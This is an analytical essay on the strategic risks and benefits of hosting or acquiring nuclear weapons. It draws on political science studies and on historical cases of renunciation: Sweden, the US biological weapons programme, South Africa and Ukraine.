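A government can accept the first three points and still want the weapons because it expects them to make war much less likely. This is essentially NATO's case for nuclear sharing. It is possible to calculate how much less likely war would have to become to justify having them.

### The break-even point

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a small country hosting no nuclear weapons faces a 1% chance of war each year. If war comes, there is a 20% chance that the enemy will hit it with a nuclear weapon. Its yearly risk of a nuclear strike is 20% of 1%, which is 0.20%, or one in 500.

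Now suppose the country accepts an ally's warheads. The enemy becomes more cautious, and the yearly chance of war falls by half, to 0.5%. But if war does come, the enemy badly wants to destroy those warheads, so the chance of a nuclear strike on the country rises to 60%. The yearly risk of a nuclear strike is now 60% of 0.5%, or 0.30%, up from 0.20% without the warheads.

To find the point where the two effects balance, write $p_0$ and $s_0$ for the chance of war and the chance of a strike in that war without the weapons, and $p_h$ and $s_h$ for the same chances with them. Hosting lowers the risk of a nuclear strike only if $p_h s_h < p_0 s_0$, which is the same as

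$$\frac{p_h}{p_0} < \frac{s_0}{s_h}$$

With 20% and 60%, the right-hand side is one third. Hosting must therefore cut the chance of war by more than two thirds, from 1% to below about 0.33%, to make the country any safer from nuclear attack. The required proportional cut is the same in a dangerous region as in a quiet one, so a threatening neighbour is not enough to show that a government should host.

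The threshold depends heavily on how likely the enemy would be to strike anyway:

| Chance of a strike in war without the weapons | Chance with them | Cut in the chance of war needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 67% |
| 40% | 60% | 33% |
| 50% | 60% | 17% |
| 60% | 60% | None |

This calculation leaves out the harm of a war that stays conventional, which makes refusal look better than it should. In the first example, hosting lowers the annual chance of war by half a percentage point and raises the annual chance of a nuclear strike by a tenth of a percentage point. Refusing is the better choice only if the strike would do more than five times as much harm as the rest of the war. One warhead on a remote airfield might not do that much harm, but one on a capital city probably would.

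### Attacks on nuclear programmes

The best evidence that a dangerous capability attracts attacks comes from countries that were trying to build a nuclear bomb, or looked as if they were. The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, counts more than a dozen occasions since 1941 on which a state attacked nuclear facilities or materials in a country that had no nuclear weapons. British commandos made the first attempt in 1942, when they failed to destroy the Norsk Hydro plant in occupied Norway, which supplied heavy water to the German bomb programme. Allied aircraft dropped hundreds of bombs on the plant in November 1943, and a few months later saboteurs sank a ferry that was taking its heavy water away. Norway had no bomb programme and no say in Germany's, but the Allies attacked the plant because Germany's programme depended on it.

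Most of the later attacks were in the Middle East. Iranian jets slightly damaged Iraq's Osiraq reactor in 1980, and Israel destroyed it the next year. Iraq bombed Iran's unfinished power station at Bushehr several times from 1984. The United States hit Iraqi nuclear sites in 1991 and 1993 and, with Britain, in 1998. Israel destroyed a Syrian reactor at al Kibar in 2007. In June 2025, after Fuhrmann wrote, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants. He also lists many plans that governments considered and dropped. In 1967 Egypt planned to destroy Dimona, Israel's main nuclear site. In the 1980s Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, but India called it off at the last minute.

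Many of these attacks took place during wars that had other causes, so the bombers might have come even without a nuclear programme. Iraq bombed Bushehr in a campaign against Iranian industry of all kinds, and the United States was already fighting Iraq in 1991. But Israel launched its raids on Osiraq in 1981 and al Kibar in 2007 only to destroy a reactor.

France had supplied Iraq's Osiraq reactor for civilian use only, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, had it under safeguards. Israel bombed the reactor because it thought Iraq could later use it for weapons. Refusing to build weapons therefore gives a country limited protection if it keeps equipment that could help build them, unless its rivals believe the refusal.

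In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) statistically analysed every case they found between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. States were more likely to do either when they had fought the other state before, when that state was highly autocratic, and when the two governments' foreign policies diverged. The coefficient for past violent conflict was 2.845 (standard error 1.006), which doesn't mean "2.8 times as likely". The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.9 to 4.8, so the direction of the effect is fairly secure but its size is very uncertain.

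In 2020 Fox and colleagues reran the data and code from Fuhrmann and Kreps's study and got the same figures. This confirmed the calculation but did not test other reasonable methods, which could give a different result because there were so few attacks in sixty years.

The study also can't measure how much a nuclear programme adds to a country's overall risk of war, because a country with no nuclear facilities can't suffer an attack on them. It can only identify which programmes are attacked. Still, it narrows the premise that enemies target the capability, since they do so when they fear its owner. Fuhrmann notes that Israel left Algeria's nuclear plants alone, in part because the two countries had never fought a major war, and that every strike on a state without the bomb hit a non-democracy, although several democracies built bombs or thought about it. Democracy protects less than this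 suggests, since Pakistan considered striking India's nuclear sites in 1984 and Egypt had a plan to strike Israel's.

Fear of the consequences seems to restrain attackers less than one might expect. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2009), in the working-paper version of the same study, reported that neither the prospect of retaliation nor international condemnation deterred states from attacking. In some individual cases, however, such fears did hold states back. India refrained from attacking Kahuta partly because it feared condemnation, and in 2007 President George W. Bush declined an Israeli request to bomb the al Kibar reactor because he expected a severe political reaction. Israel then bombed the reactor itself.

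Attacking a state that has finished weapons is riskier because it can retaliate with them. The Soviet Union considered attacking China's nuclear sites in 1969, five years after the first Chinese test, but did not. Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor in 1991, when Israel already had a bomb, but missed. These cases suggest that the danger of attack is greatest when a programme is close enough to success to frighten a rival but cannot yet deter one.

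Owning nuclear weapons does not prevent every kind of attack either. An opinion piece, Kritik Bakış's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence*, mentions Iranian attacks on Israeli cities and the fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025. More systematic evidence comes from Trager (2024), *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, which studies pairs of states that move into nuclear stability, usually meaning that neither could destroy the other's ability to retaliate. This move is associated with a 950% rise in the probability of a militarised dispute between the two, making it about ten and a half times as high. The theory is that rivals who are confident neither will start a nuclear war feel freer to fight small wars. If that is right, the single "chance of war" in the arithmetic combines two opposite effects, because weapons could make large wars rarer and small ones more common.

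### Crises over hosted weapons

Unlike Iraq or Syria, a country that hosts another state's nuclear weapons already has weapons on its territory, and an enemy that attacks them attacks the forces of a nuclear power.

The Cuban missile crisis, the obvious example for the target argument, was unusual. Avey (2017), in *The Historical Rarity of Foreign-Deployed Nuclear Weapon Crises*, examined every foreign nuclear deployment and concluded that few caused a crisis, because few threatened a rival enough to make it act forcefully. He argues that a crisis is likely only when the rival regards the area as vital and the weapons also threaten to embolden the country that sends them or the country that hosts them.

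Most of NATO's hosts did not meet these conditions as Cuba did. Norway might have, because it is close to the Kola Peninsula. If Avey is right, the Norwegian government had better reason to worry about a crisis than, say, the Dutch government, and the target argument is stronger for some countries than others. Russian weapons in Belarus are a recent test. Sorg (2025), in *Nuclear Belarus*, judges that Moscow mainly aims to deter Western interference in Belarus and to advance its own strategic interests, including intimidating NATO. He lists escalation and unauthorised use among the risks. NATO governments have objected to the weapons but have not used force to remove them.

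Whether hosts become bolder is still an open question. According to the Belfer Center's seminar announcement *Nuclear Security Guarantees and the Risk of Interstate Conflict*, Sorg's research addresses whether protected states start more disputes, which scholars have studied much less than the effects of owning nuclear weapons.

### Whether hosting deters attack

The fourth premise depends on how much deterrence a refuser gives up. For a country such as Norway, the right comparison is between a nuclear umbrella with weapons on its soil and the same umbrella without them.

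Fuhrmann and Sechser (2014), in *Signaling Alliance Commitments*, compared allies that hosted foreign nuclear weapons with allies that did not, using data on deployments from 1950 to 2000. They distinguished two ways a protector can show that it means its promise. It can sign a public treaty, which it could break only by damaging its reputation, or it can commit resources in advance, for example by moving warheads to the ally's territory. If committing resources in advance adds credibility, allies that host the weapons should be attacked less often than allies that do not.

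*To help allies, send security guarantees, not nuclear bombs* counts 23 publicly known nuclear deployments since 1945. Hosting the weapons had no effect on how likely an ally was to be attacked, with a statistically negligible difference between hosts and other countries. A formal alliance with a nuclear power was one of the best protections identified, and far more effective than an ordinary alliance.

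This result removes the main argument for hosting, that the weapons make an attack less likely. It also counts against the claim that hosting provokes enemies into starting wars, since hosts did not suffer more attacks. The remaining part of the target argument is that hosting affects where an enemy would strike once a war had begun. If hosting leaves the imaginary country's chance of war at 1% but raises its chance of being struck in a war from 20% to 60%, its yearly risk of being struck triples from 0.20% to 0.60%. On those numbers, an ally that already has an umbrella should refuse the warheads.

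The most serious reason for caution is that the most endangered countries may have been the most likely to host. Lee (2023), in *Nuclear Receptivity on the Frontline*, explains the difference between Norway and South Korea mainly by geography. South Korea was exposed to invasion and wanted American nuclear weapons, while Norway had natural barriers and could leave the nuclear role to other allies. Equal rates of attack on hosts and non-hosts could then mean that the weapons worked, by lowering the risk to a country like South Korea to that of a safer ally. Statistical controls can correct only for the dangers that researchers can measure.

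Counting hosts also involves judgement. Lee lists Japan as having hosted no nuclear weapons, despite those on Okinawa, and lists Greenland as a host but Denmark as a non-host. With only 23 deployments to study, a few such decisions could change a result, and a moderate benefit would be hard to detect. A finding of "no measurable effect" therefore rules out a large protective effect more firmly than a small one, and a small one is enough to offset the added risk of hosting when the enemy would probably strike anyway.

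*The Truth About Tripwires* (2021), a study of troop deployments, argues that a substantial American force in South Korea deterred a North Korean attack in 1949, while a small one failed to in 1950. On this account, troops stationed in a country can deter an attack if there are enough of them to affect the fighting. The hundred or so gravity bombs at six European bases are only partly comparable to a small force of troops, since even one of the bombs can do more damage than a small garrison.

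Svein Efjestad, for many years the Norwegian defence ministry's director general for security policy, reaches a different conclusion from Fuhrmann and Sechser. In *The future of the US nuclear guarantee* (2024), he argues that a nuclear umbrella stays credible only with modern forces, visible exercises and political solidarity, and that the American bombs in Europe remain important despite being a small part of the American arsenal. This is an informed judgement that he does not test against cases. It does not necessarily conflict with Norway's refusal, since he also recommends that European countries let American strategic aircraft operate in their airspace, which a country can do without storing a warhead.

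Hosting is also supposed to reassure the host's own population. In a 2024 dissertation, Sorg found that stationed troops and nuclear weapons made citizens feel less need for defence but did not necessarily make them feel more protected.

Fuhrmann and Sechser's data also end in 2000, and the world has changed since then. Rühle (2026), in *U.S. Extended Nuclear Deterrence*, writes that the West had rarely questioned extended deterrence seriously until recently, and that allies now fear the United States may withdraw its nuclear umbrella. Bombs stored in an allied country could matter more when allies doubt the American promise to defend them, because removing the bombs would be visible. But an American president who no longer wanted to defend Europe would have little reason to use them, wherever they were.

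### Where an enemy would strike

No country that hosts another state's nuclear weapons has ever been attacked with nuclear weapons. The United States carried out the only two nuclear strikes in war, against Japan in 1945, when no other country had nuclear weapons. The Cato Institute's *How Dangerous?* urges strategists to rely more on history than on theory, but history offers no cases here, so any figure like the 60% in the example is a guess. Statistics on attacks can't supply the figure either, because they measure how often wars and disputes begin, not what a nuclear power would target in a war that has never happened.

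Military plans provide indirect evidence that hosting nuclear weapons can make a country a target. Efjestad writes that by the end of the 1970s NATO had about 7,000 tactical nuclear weapons in Europe, including artillery shells, short-range missiles and bombs. Until the end of the Cold War, NATO's strategy was to use nuclear weapons if it could not stop a Soviet-led invasion by conventional means. A Soviet general preparing to invade West Germany therefore had a strong reason to destroy those weapons at the outset, before NATO decided to fire them. He had another reason after 1979, when NATO chose to station 464 cruise missiles and 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles in Western Europe, within reach of Soviet territory. Efjestad notes that the missiles' short flight times raised concerns about stability as well as defence.

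This suggests that a weapon attracts a first strike when it can hit something the enemy values, sits in a place the enemy knows, and can be destroyed before it is used. Bombs in vaults at a few known airfields meet all three conditions, while missiles in a submarine at sea do not, though the submarine's home port might. Some Iraqi nuclear sites survived the 1991 Gulf War undamaged, partly because the Americans did not know that they existed or where they were. Hiding a capability can therefore be an alternative to refusing it, if a state can keep the secret.

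Target lists from war plans would be better evidence, but governments guard them closely, and they would need careful reading. The Federation of American Scientists' *Planning for the Unthinkable* (2025), a survey of what nuclear-armed states aim at, describes a renewed debate about which targets those states would choose. A planner with thousands of warheads can assign one to nearly every military airfield in an enemy alliance, so countries that host nuclear weapons and countries that refuse them would look much the same on the list, although a planner with fewer warheads would have distinguished between them. It would be more useful to take two similar airfields in the same plan, one with stored nuclear weapons and one without, and compare how early the planner meant to hit each and with how many warheads.

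Critics of the target argument say that ports and airfields are targets anyway. This is often true, and it was a good reply to the worry, in Finland's 2026 debate, that lifting the legal ban would endanger Finnish air bases. But it only weakens the argument. In the table above, if the enemy would already strike with 50% probability, hosting needs to cut the chance of war by only a sixth to offset the added risk. Strikes also differ in severity. An enemy can put an ordinary runway out of action for a time with conventional missiles, and might not use nuclear weapons. Warheads in a hardened underground vault give it a reason to use something much more powerful. Hosting may therefore turn a base that was already a target into a nuclear target, which matters to the people living near it.

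Others object that an enemy may strike an ally simply because it is an ally. If NATO were at war with Russia, Norway would be too, and Russia would not spare it because of a 1957 speech declining to host nuclear weapons. But membership does not determine where the first nuclear weapon would land. An attacker trying to frighten the alliance into stopping might strike a host's air base because it is the most obviously military target. It might instead strike a refuser's air base, hoping that the Americans would hesitate more to respond if none of their own weapons or crews had been hit. Nobody knows which consideration would matter more to an attacker, and defenders of refusal tend to leave out the second possibility.

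### Spreading the weapons over more sites

Supporters of hosting argue that dispersing weapons makes everyone safer. An enemy may be tempted to attack an arsenal it can destroy by hitting a few places, but it probably won't if the weapons could be in forty. Fuhrmann makes a similar point about nuclear programmes. Iraq and Syria each had one essential site when Israel attacked, whereas Iran had several, which made a raid less likely to succeed. Dispersal does not always prevent an attack, however, as Israel and the United States still attacked Iran's sites in 2025.

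France's offer to base nuclear-armed aircraft temporarily in allied countries reflects the same thinking. The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, wrote in March 2026 that this would add strategic depth, or more room to keep forces out of an enemy's reach. France will also stop disclosing the size of its arsenal, to make an enemy's planning harder.

Spreading an arsenal across more bases protects the weapons, but not necessarily the places that host them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an enemy has ten missiles to fire at the aircraft. If there are five bases, it can hit each of them twice. If there are forty, it can hit ten, so twice as many places are hit. The chance of being hit falls from certainty to one in four for each of the original five bases, and rises from zero to one in four for a country that had no such base before. An enemy that sees it can't destroy the arsenal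 may not fire at all, which is the point of dispersal. So the alliance as a whole may gain from a lower chance of war while the new hosts carry most of the new risk. The owner of the weapons and the countries that already hosted them benefit much more than the new hosts do.

### The risk of coercion

A country that refuses nuclear weapons may avoid attack but still have to give in to a threat. A nuclear-armed neighbour could demand territory or a change of government, and the country would have nothing comparable to threaten in return. Strategists call such a threat compellent because it is meant to make another state do something rather than refrain from it.

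*Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, which examines all the cases since 1945, finds that nuclear arsenals matter more when a threat comes as a surprise than when a crisis builds slowly. In a slow crisis, a state that expects to lose can back out early. The states that stay in tend to be well matched in commitment and capability, so the outcome depends on the signals they send each other during the crisis. The target of a surprise threat has had no chance to back out, so the two sides' nuclear capabilities should influence who prevails. A government without nuclear weapons is therefore most vulnerable to a sudden demand. The main case studies are the American demand for Japan's surrender in 1945 and the Sino-Soviet crisis of 1969.

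Accepting an ally's warheads would not give such a government much more bargaining power, because the protector decides whether to use them and can make the same threat with weapons based at home. Hosting helps against coercion only if the weapons make the protector's promise more believable. Fuhrmann and Sechser tested that claim with respect to attacks and did not find support for it. Threats short of an attack would need a separate test.

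Building one's own arsenal is different, because the owner decides. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Nonproliferation and strategic stability as US extended nuclear deterrence erodes* (2026), Norway, West Germany, Japan and South Korea were among the many countries that considered or started their own nuclear weapons programmes between the 1950s and the 1970s. Washington tried to dissuade them mostly by offering security assurances. A country that accepts such a promise and turns down a bomb gives up some deterrence and receives some in exchange, as long as the promise holds. A country with no nuclear ally, such as Ukraine, receives nothing in exchange, and the fourth premise is hardest to defend in its case.

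## Countries that gave up weapons they could have had

Sweden, like Ukraine, had no nuclear ally when it made its choice. It was neutral and a short flight from the Soviet Union. By the late 1960s its programme could have produced nuclear weapons within a few years, according to *The Swedish Plans to Acquire Nuclear Weapons, 1945-1968* (Jonter, 2010). In August 1968 it signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and promised not to acquire them. The United States, South Africa and Ukraine went further and gave up weapons already on their territory.

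### Why a state might turn down a bomb

Realists, who explain world politics by states' concern for their own security, would expect a state that can build a nuclear bomb to want one. In *Power versus Prudence* (2000), the political scientist T. V. Paul agrees that states seek security but argues that building a bomb can make them less safe. It alarms the neighbours, who may build their own, look for a stronger ally or attack before the bomb is ready.

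In a quiet region, a nuclear weapon creates enemies that the state did not have. In a region with a long and violent rivalry, the enemy is already hostile, so the state has less goodwill to lose and more to gain from deterrence. Paul therefore predicts that states other than the great powers will tend to give up nuclear weapons where conflict is low or moderate, and to seek them where they face what he calls enduring rivalries. He also expects restraint where a state's security is closely tied to that of its allies and adversaries. He tests the idea on pairs of similar states, including Germany and Japan, Argentina and Brazil, and Sweden and Switzerland.

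South Korea is hard to explain with the regional half of Paul's theory, because it lies beside one of the world's most dangerous borders and has no nuclear weapons. Other realists have a simpler explanation, that the United States promised to protect it. Jonter reviews this and other rivals to Paul's theory in a chapter of Jonter and Rosengren (2012), *Swedish Disarmament Policy during the Cold War*. One school credits the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offers its members civilian nuclear trade in return for restraint. Etel Solingen, another political scientist, objects that signing the treaty doesn't prove that it caused a state's restraint, since pressure from a great power, a security guarantee or domestic politics might have produced it anyway. She herself attributes restraint to domestic politics, arguing that leaders whose support depends on foreign trade and investment have more to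 lose from the sanctions and suspicion that a bomb brings.

Maria Rost Rublee attributes restraint to a norm against spreading nuclear weapons that developed from the mid-1950s. She distinguishes three ways the norm can work. A government may still want the bomb but decide that the harm from others' disapproval would outweigh the benefits. It may come to believe that the bomb would make it less safe. Or it may copy states it admires and wants to be associated with.

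These explanations differ on when a government would change its mind. A government that relies on an ally's protection would probably reconsider if it began to doubt that ally, and one that relies on a calm region would probably reconsider if a new rivalry emerged. A government that has come to think of the bomb as harmful in itself would probably hold out longer in both situations. In practice, several of these causes usually operate at once, as they did in Sweden.

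### Sweden's programme

The Swedish military asked for a study of nuclear weapons within weeks of the bombing of Hiroshima. The defence research institute later designed a programme to make 100 tactical weapons for delivery by Swedish-built aircraft (Jonter, 2019, *Getting rid of the Swedish bomb*). The commander-in-chief, Nils Swedlund, argued publicly for the weapons in 1954. He wanted them mainly for use against an invading force, and secondly as a deterrent. Supporters thought a neutral country needed a strong defence for both blocs to believe in its neutrality.

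Jonter (2001), in *Sweden and the Bomb*, dates Sweden's latent capability, meaning its ability to begin concrete preparations for nuclear weapons, to 1955, two years earlier than the usual estimate. But even in 1968 Sweden had no plant to extract plutonium from used reactor fuel and no secure supply of the heavy water its reactors needed. Its aircraft would also have needed more work before they could carry the bombs.

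Sweden had tied its nuclear weapons project to civilian nuclear power. It chose reactors that ran on natural uranium because it had large deposits and did not want to depend on American fuel and the conditions attached to it. These reactors were also well suited to producing plutonium for weapons. The plan proved slow and difficult. At the end of the 1950s the United States cut the price of enriched uranium and required buyers to promise not to use it for bombs. Enriched uranium fuels a different type of reactor, whose waste is a poorer source of weapons material. After that, the Swedish design made little commercial sense. *Sweden* (2020), a short history in The National Interest, suggests that the delay alone probably kept the military from getting a bomb, as it moved the expected date from 1966 to 1972.

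The delay mattered partly because it gave opponents time to organise. The governing Social Democrats were divided, and two women on the party board, Inga Thorsson and Ulla Lindström, walked out of a meeting on the question in 1956. Prime Minister Tage Erlander, who had at first favoured the bomb, dealt with the split by postponing the decision. In July 1958 parliament approved money only for research on protecting Sweden against nuclear attack. That label was partly a cover, as Jonter found in declassified files that the research institute exceeded its limits at least a couple of times to keep open the option of building a bomb. Meanwhile, public opinion turned against a Swedish bomb, from 40% in favour and 36% opposed in 1957 to 17% in favour and 69% opposed by 1965.

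The foreign minister, Östen Undén, brought into the debate the argument that nuclear weapons would make Sweden a target. In a 2020 paper published in Japanese, Jonter writes that Undén thought Swedish nuclear weapons could provoke a preventive nuclear strike by the Soviet Union. According to a summary of Cole (1996), *Atomic Bombast*, the Soviets warned Sweden that there was no such thing as a neutral nuclear deterrent, and Swedish leaders concluded that a bomb would make their country a more likely target in a war between the blocs. By 1961 Erlander was also telling Undén that the weapons would make Sweden more vulnerable.

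The argument that the bomb would invite a Soviet strike was sound as far as it went, because short-range weapons at known airfields give an enemy a reason to strike early. Its influence on the outcome is less clear. Undén also opposed the bomb because he preferred international disarmament. Erlander had begun to have doubts by the end of 1957, when the issue was threatening to split his party. The danger of a Soviet strike may have been his reason, or a respectable justification for a choice he needed to make anyway.

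The armed forces had other motives. The army and navy expected the air force to take most of the nuclear money, and the air force feared that a nuclear programme would threaten its new fighter. Officers also came to believe that the United States would defend Sweden. An American policy document of 1960 said that Washington should be prepared to help if the Soviet bloc attacked Sweden alone. Wennstrom, who makes the case for a Swedish bomb in the British magazine *The Spectator*, lists an American promise of a nuclear guarantee among the reasons Sweden dropped its plans. Jonter found no evidence that Washington ever told the Swedish government it intended to help, though close contacts between the two militaries seem to have left Swedish officers in little doubt. In *Sweden Without the Bomb*, an earlier study for the RAND Corporation, Cole calls this belief in protection that nobody had formally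 offered "a most astonishing logic".

Switzerland helps test these explanations. It too was neutral, tied its weapons plans to civilian reactors and came to depend on American technology. But Swiss voters rejected a constitutional ban on nuclear weapons in 1962, and Switzerland still gave up its plans, signing the treaty in 1969 and ratifying it in 1977. Public opposition to the weapons was therefore not essential. Both countries faced technical delays and American leverage, and both had a fairly peaceful neighbourhood. This gives some support to both Paul's explanation and the alliance explanation, but does not decide between them.

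Sweden used its restraint as a diplomatic tool even before it had finally decided against nuclear weapons. In 1961 Undén proposed at the United Nations a club of states that would promise not to make nuclear weapons or store them for others. The Swedish government said it was ready to join a nuclear-free zone in Europe if the nuclear powers agreed to stop testing. The club was never formed. Sweden then helped negotiate the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted weaker disarmament promises from the nuclear powers than it had wanted. According to Brodén and colleagues, disarmament diplomacy gave both sides of the Swedish debate a way to abandon the weapons plans.

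Nobody attacked Sweden after it gave up its programme, but this is weak evidence for the target argument, because nobody attacked it in the 1950s either, when it was working on the bomb. Whether Sweden will build a bomb is also less settled than the treaty suggests. In October 2025, amid rumours that Sweden might restart its programme, the chief of defence, General Michael Claesson, told Allen (2025) that there was no such plan (*Sweden's Top General Sets Record Straight on Rumors Over Nuclear Weapons Program*). OSW's *Sweden and the erosion of the nuclear taboo* reports that a few months later he said Europeans should consider developing their own deterrent to depend less on the United States. Sweden's doubts about America have led it to seek French protection, but its government still isn't proposing a Swedish bomb. This fits the alliance explanation better than the idea that Swedish leaders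 came to reject nuclear deterrence altogether.

### The United States and biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, whatever other countries did. The country had been making them since the Second World War and held stocks of anthrax and other agents. Nixon renounced all use of them, even in retaliation, limited research to defensive work such as vaccines, and ordered the Defense Department to plan the destruction of the stocks. In February 1970 he added toxins, the poisons that living organisms produce. He kept chemical weapons but promised not to use them first.

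The decision followed a review that Defense Secretary Melvin Laird had requested. Public pressure had been growing since 1968, when thousands of sheep died near an army test site in Utah after a trial of nerve gas, a chemical weapon. Scientists who advised the White House, including the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, made two main arguments.

The first argument against biological weapons was that they would do little for a country that had nuclear ones. Germs take days to make soldiers ill, so they can't stop an attack in progress, and weather makes the results hard to predict. An epidemic could spread to the attacker's own troops or to neutral countries. Biological weapons also added almost nothing as a deterrent, because the United States could answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons.

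The second argument was that by working on biological weapons, the United States was showing other countries that the weapons were worth having and developing methods they might copy. Trials over the Pacific in the 1960s had suggested that aircraft could spread infectious agents over very large areas. Biological weapons were also far cheaper than nuclear ones, so many more governments could afford them. A rich country with nuclear weapons had the most to lose if poor countries acquired a cheap way to kill on a similar scale. The argument is close to Paul's point about alarmed neighbours, but the worry here was imitation rather than attack.

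The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep some ability to produce germ weapons, partly because the Soviet Union was thought to have them. The advisers replied that Soviet germ weapons didn't justify American ones if nuclear weapons already deterred their use. Nixon's decision therefore didn't depend on Soviet restraint, and the United States destroyed its stocks between 1971 and 1973.

A treaty followed quickly. Britain had already proposed dealing with biological weapons separately from chemical ones, but the Soviet Union opposed this until March 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force in 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological agents for hostile purposes. It provides for no inspections, partly because the negotiators thought the weapons had little military value, so cheating would bring little advantage.

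The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then enlarged its weapons programme. From the early 1970s it built up Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical company. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow did not admit the real cause until 1992.

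Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who emigrated to the United States that year, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's renunciation and assumed the Americans had just hidden their programme better. Raymond Garthoff, a retired American diplomat, argued that American intelligence had added to this distrust by feeding Moscow false reports of secret weapons work, hoping the Soviets would waste money competing.

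Critics of unilateral restraint reasonably cite this case, since the Soviet Union secretly sped up its programme after the United States stopped. But the Soviet programme began before the American renunciation and continued while the United States had biological weapons, so an American arsenal would probably not have ended it. The United States also lost little, because it kept the nuclear deterrent it relied on, and it no longer set an example for other governments to follow. Iraq and South Africa still worked on biological weapons in the 1980s, and we cannot know how many other governments would have done so if the leading military power had continued to show that it valued them.

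### South Africa's six bombs

South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then dismantled all of them. Its white minority government started the work in the 1970s, when it was fighting Soviet- and Cuban-backed forces in Angola and most of the world shunned it because of apartheid. It completed six bombs that used highly enriched uranium and had started on a seventh.

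South Africa's military planners intended to use nuclear weapons to frighten the United States into intervening, and did not expect to win a war with them. The government would say nothing about the weapons at first. If the country came under serious threat, it would tell Western powers privately that it had them, and if that brought no help, it would reveal them publicly or carry out a test. The weapons were a substitute for the nuclear protection that no other country would promise an apartheid government.

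F. W. de Klerk became president of South Africa in 1989 and soon ordered its nuclear bombs dismantled. Technicians took them apart and melted down the uranium, and in July 1991 the country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. De Klerk told parliament about the bombs only in March 1993, after the work was done. He said the threat had gone because Cuban troops were leaving Angola, Namibia had become independent and the Cold War was over. He added that the bombs had become an obstacle to better relations with other countries.

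Observers have suspected another motive, that the outgoing government did not want to leave nuclear weapons to the African National Congress, the liberation movement likely to win a free election. The timing fits this suspicion and de Klerk's account equally well, and the government destroyed most of the technical records before its announcement. Paul's theory and Solingen's both explain the case easily. A violent region had become calmer, as Paul's theory requires, and a government that wanted an end to sanctions had come to power, as Solingen's requires. Alliance protection explains little, because South Africa never obtained any.

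International inspectors examined South Africa's programme and found no sign that any bombs remained. The country kept the uranium, enough for several new weapons, under international safeguards. Its standing rose quickly. In 1995, under Nelson Mandela, it helped to persuade the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to extend the treaty indefinitely, arguing with unusual authority because it had given up an arsenal. No one has invaded it, but the danger had receded before it dismantled the bombs, so its later safety doesn't show that giving them up made it safer.

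### Ukraine and the Budapest Memorandum

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, about 1,900 strategic warheads were on Ukrainian territory, more than in any country except Russia and the United States, together with missiles and bombers to carry them. Several thousand tactical warheads were also there, and these went to Russia by May 1992. Ukraine had said in its 1990 declaration of sovereignty that it would not accept, make or acquire nuclear weapons, and after the 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident most Ukrainians had little wish for anything nuclear. But some members of parliament began to argue that the country should not hand over the strategic weapons without getting something in return.

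Ukraine's government bargained for over two years. In January 1994 Ukraine, Russia and the United States agreed that the warheads in Ukraine would go to Russia for dismantling, and that Ukraine would receive American aid and reactor fuel made from the warheads' uranium. On 5 December 1994, as Ukraine joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it signed a memorandum in Budapest with Russia, the United States and Britain. The three nuclear powers promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to threaten or use force against it. They also promised to go to the UN Security Council if anyone attacked or threatened it with nuclear weapons, and to consult if questions arose about the commitments. None of them promised to defend it. The last warhead left Ukraine in 1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and began a full-scale invasion in February 2022.

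One view is that disarming invited the invasion. The American political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in 1993 that Ukraine needed a nuclear deterrent because Russia might one day try to retake it and the West would not defend it. Russia has since invaded, and no Western state has sent its own forces to fight. Bill Clinton, who signed the memorandum for the United States, said in 2023 that he regretted persuading Ukraine to give up the weapons. Russia has also been much more careful with nuclear-armed NATO members than with Ukraine.

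The other reading is that Ukraine never had a usable deterrent to give up. Officers in Moscow controlled the launch codes. Ukraine could guard the warheads and perhaps stop a launch, but could not order one. Its engineers had built some of the missiles and might have replaced the control systems within several months to a few years, by most estimates. The warheads would still have needed spare parts and regular maintenance from Russian plants, and Ukraine could not produce fissile material. The missiles were designed to reach America and were badly suited to nearby targets. In 1993 prices in Ukraine rose by more than 10,000%. The government depended on Russian gas that it could not pay for, and Washington made clear that it would withhold aid and normal relations if Ukraine kept the warheads.

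An attempt to take control would also have risked a preventive attack like those on other unfinished programmes, and Russian troops were still in Ukraine, at the naval base in Crimea.

The second reading better describes what Ukraine could choose in 1994. The first is still partly right, because a Ukraine that had somehow kept a working arsenal through those years might well have escaped invasion. Ukraine's engineers were capable enough to make that imaginable, so the case counts partly as self-exclusion. But the loss of the warheads can't by itself explain the war. Kazakhstan and Belarus sent theirs to Russia in the same years, as The National Interest notes, and Russia has invaded neither, because it didn't have the ambitions there that it had in Ukraine. A stronger complaint is that Ukraine got too little in exchange. The memorandum gave it no defence commitment, and its only recourse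 was the Security Council, where Russia has a veto.

### When giving up a weapon works

The clearest pattern in the four cases is that giving up a weapon went well for governments that no longer needed it or could meet the need another way. The United States had nuclear weapons to deter a germ attack. Sweden had strong conventional forces and good reason to expect American help. By 1990 South Africa no longer faced the enemy that its bombs were meant for. Ukraine had a hostile neighbour whose intentions it couldn't predict, a weak army and no protector. Other countries' interests mattered more than their signed promises. The United States never told Sweden that it would help, but it would probably have had strong reasons to do so, while the three powers that signed promises to Ukraine left themselves free to stay out of a war.

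Governments tend to give up weapons that they don't need, so their later safety may have little to do with giving them up. This limits what we can learn from these cases. We could learn more if many countries had disarmed in the face of a serious threat, but Ukraine is almost the only one that did.

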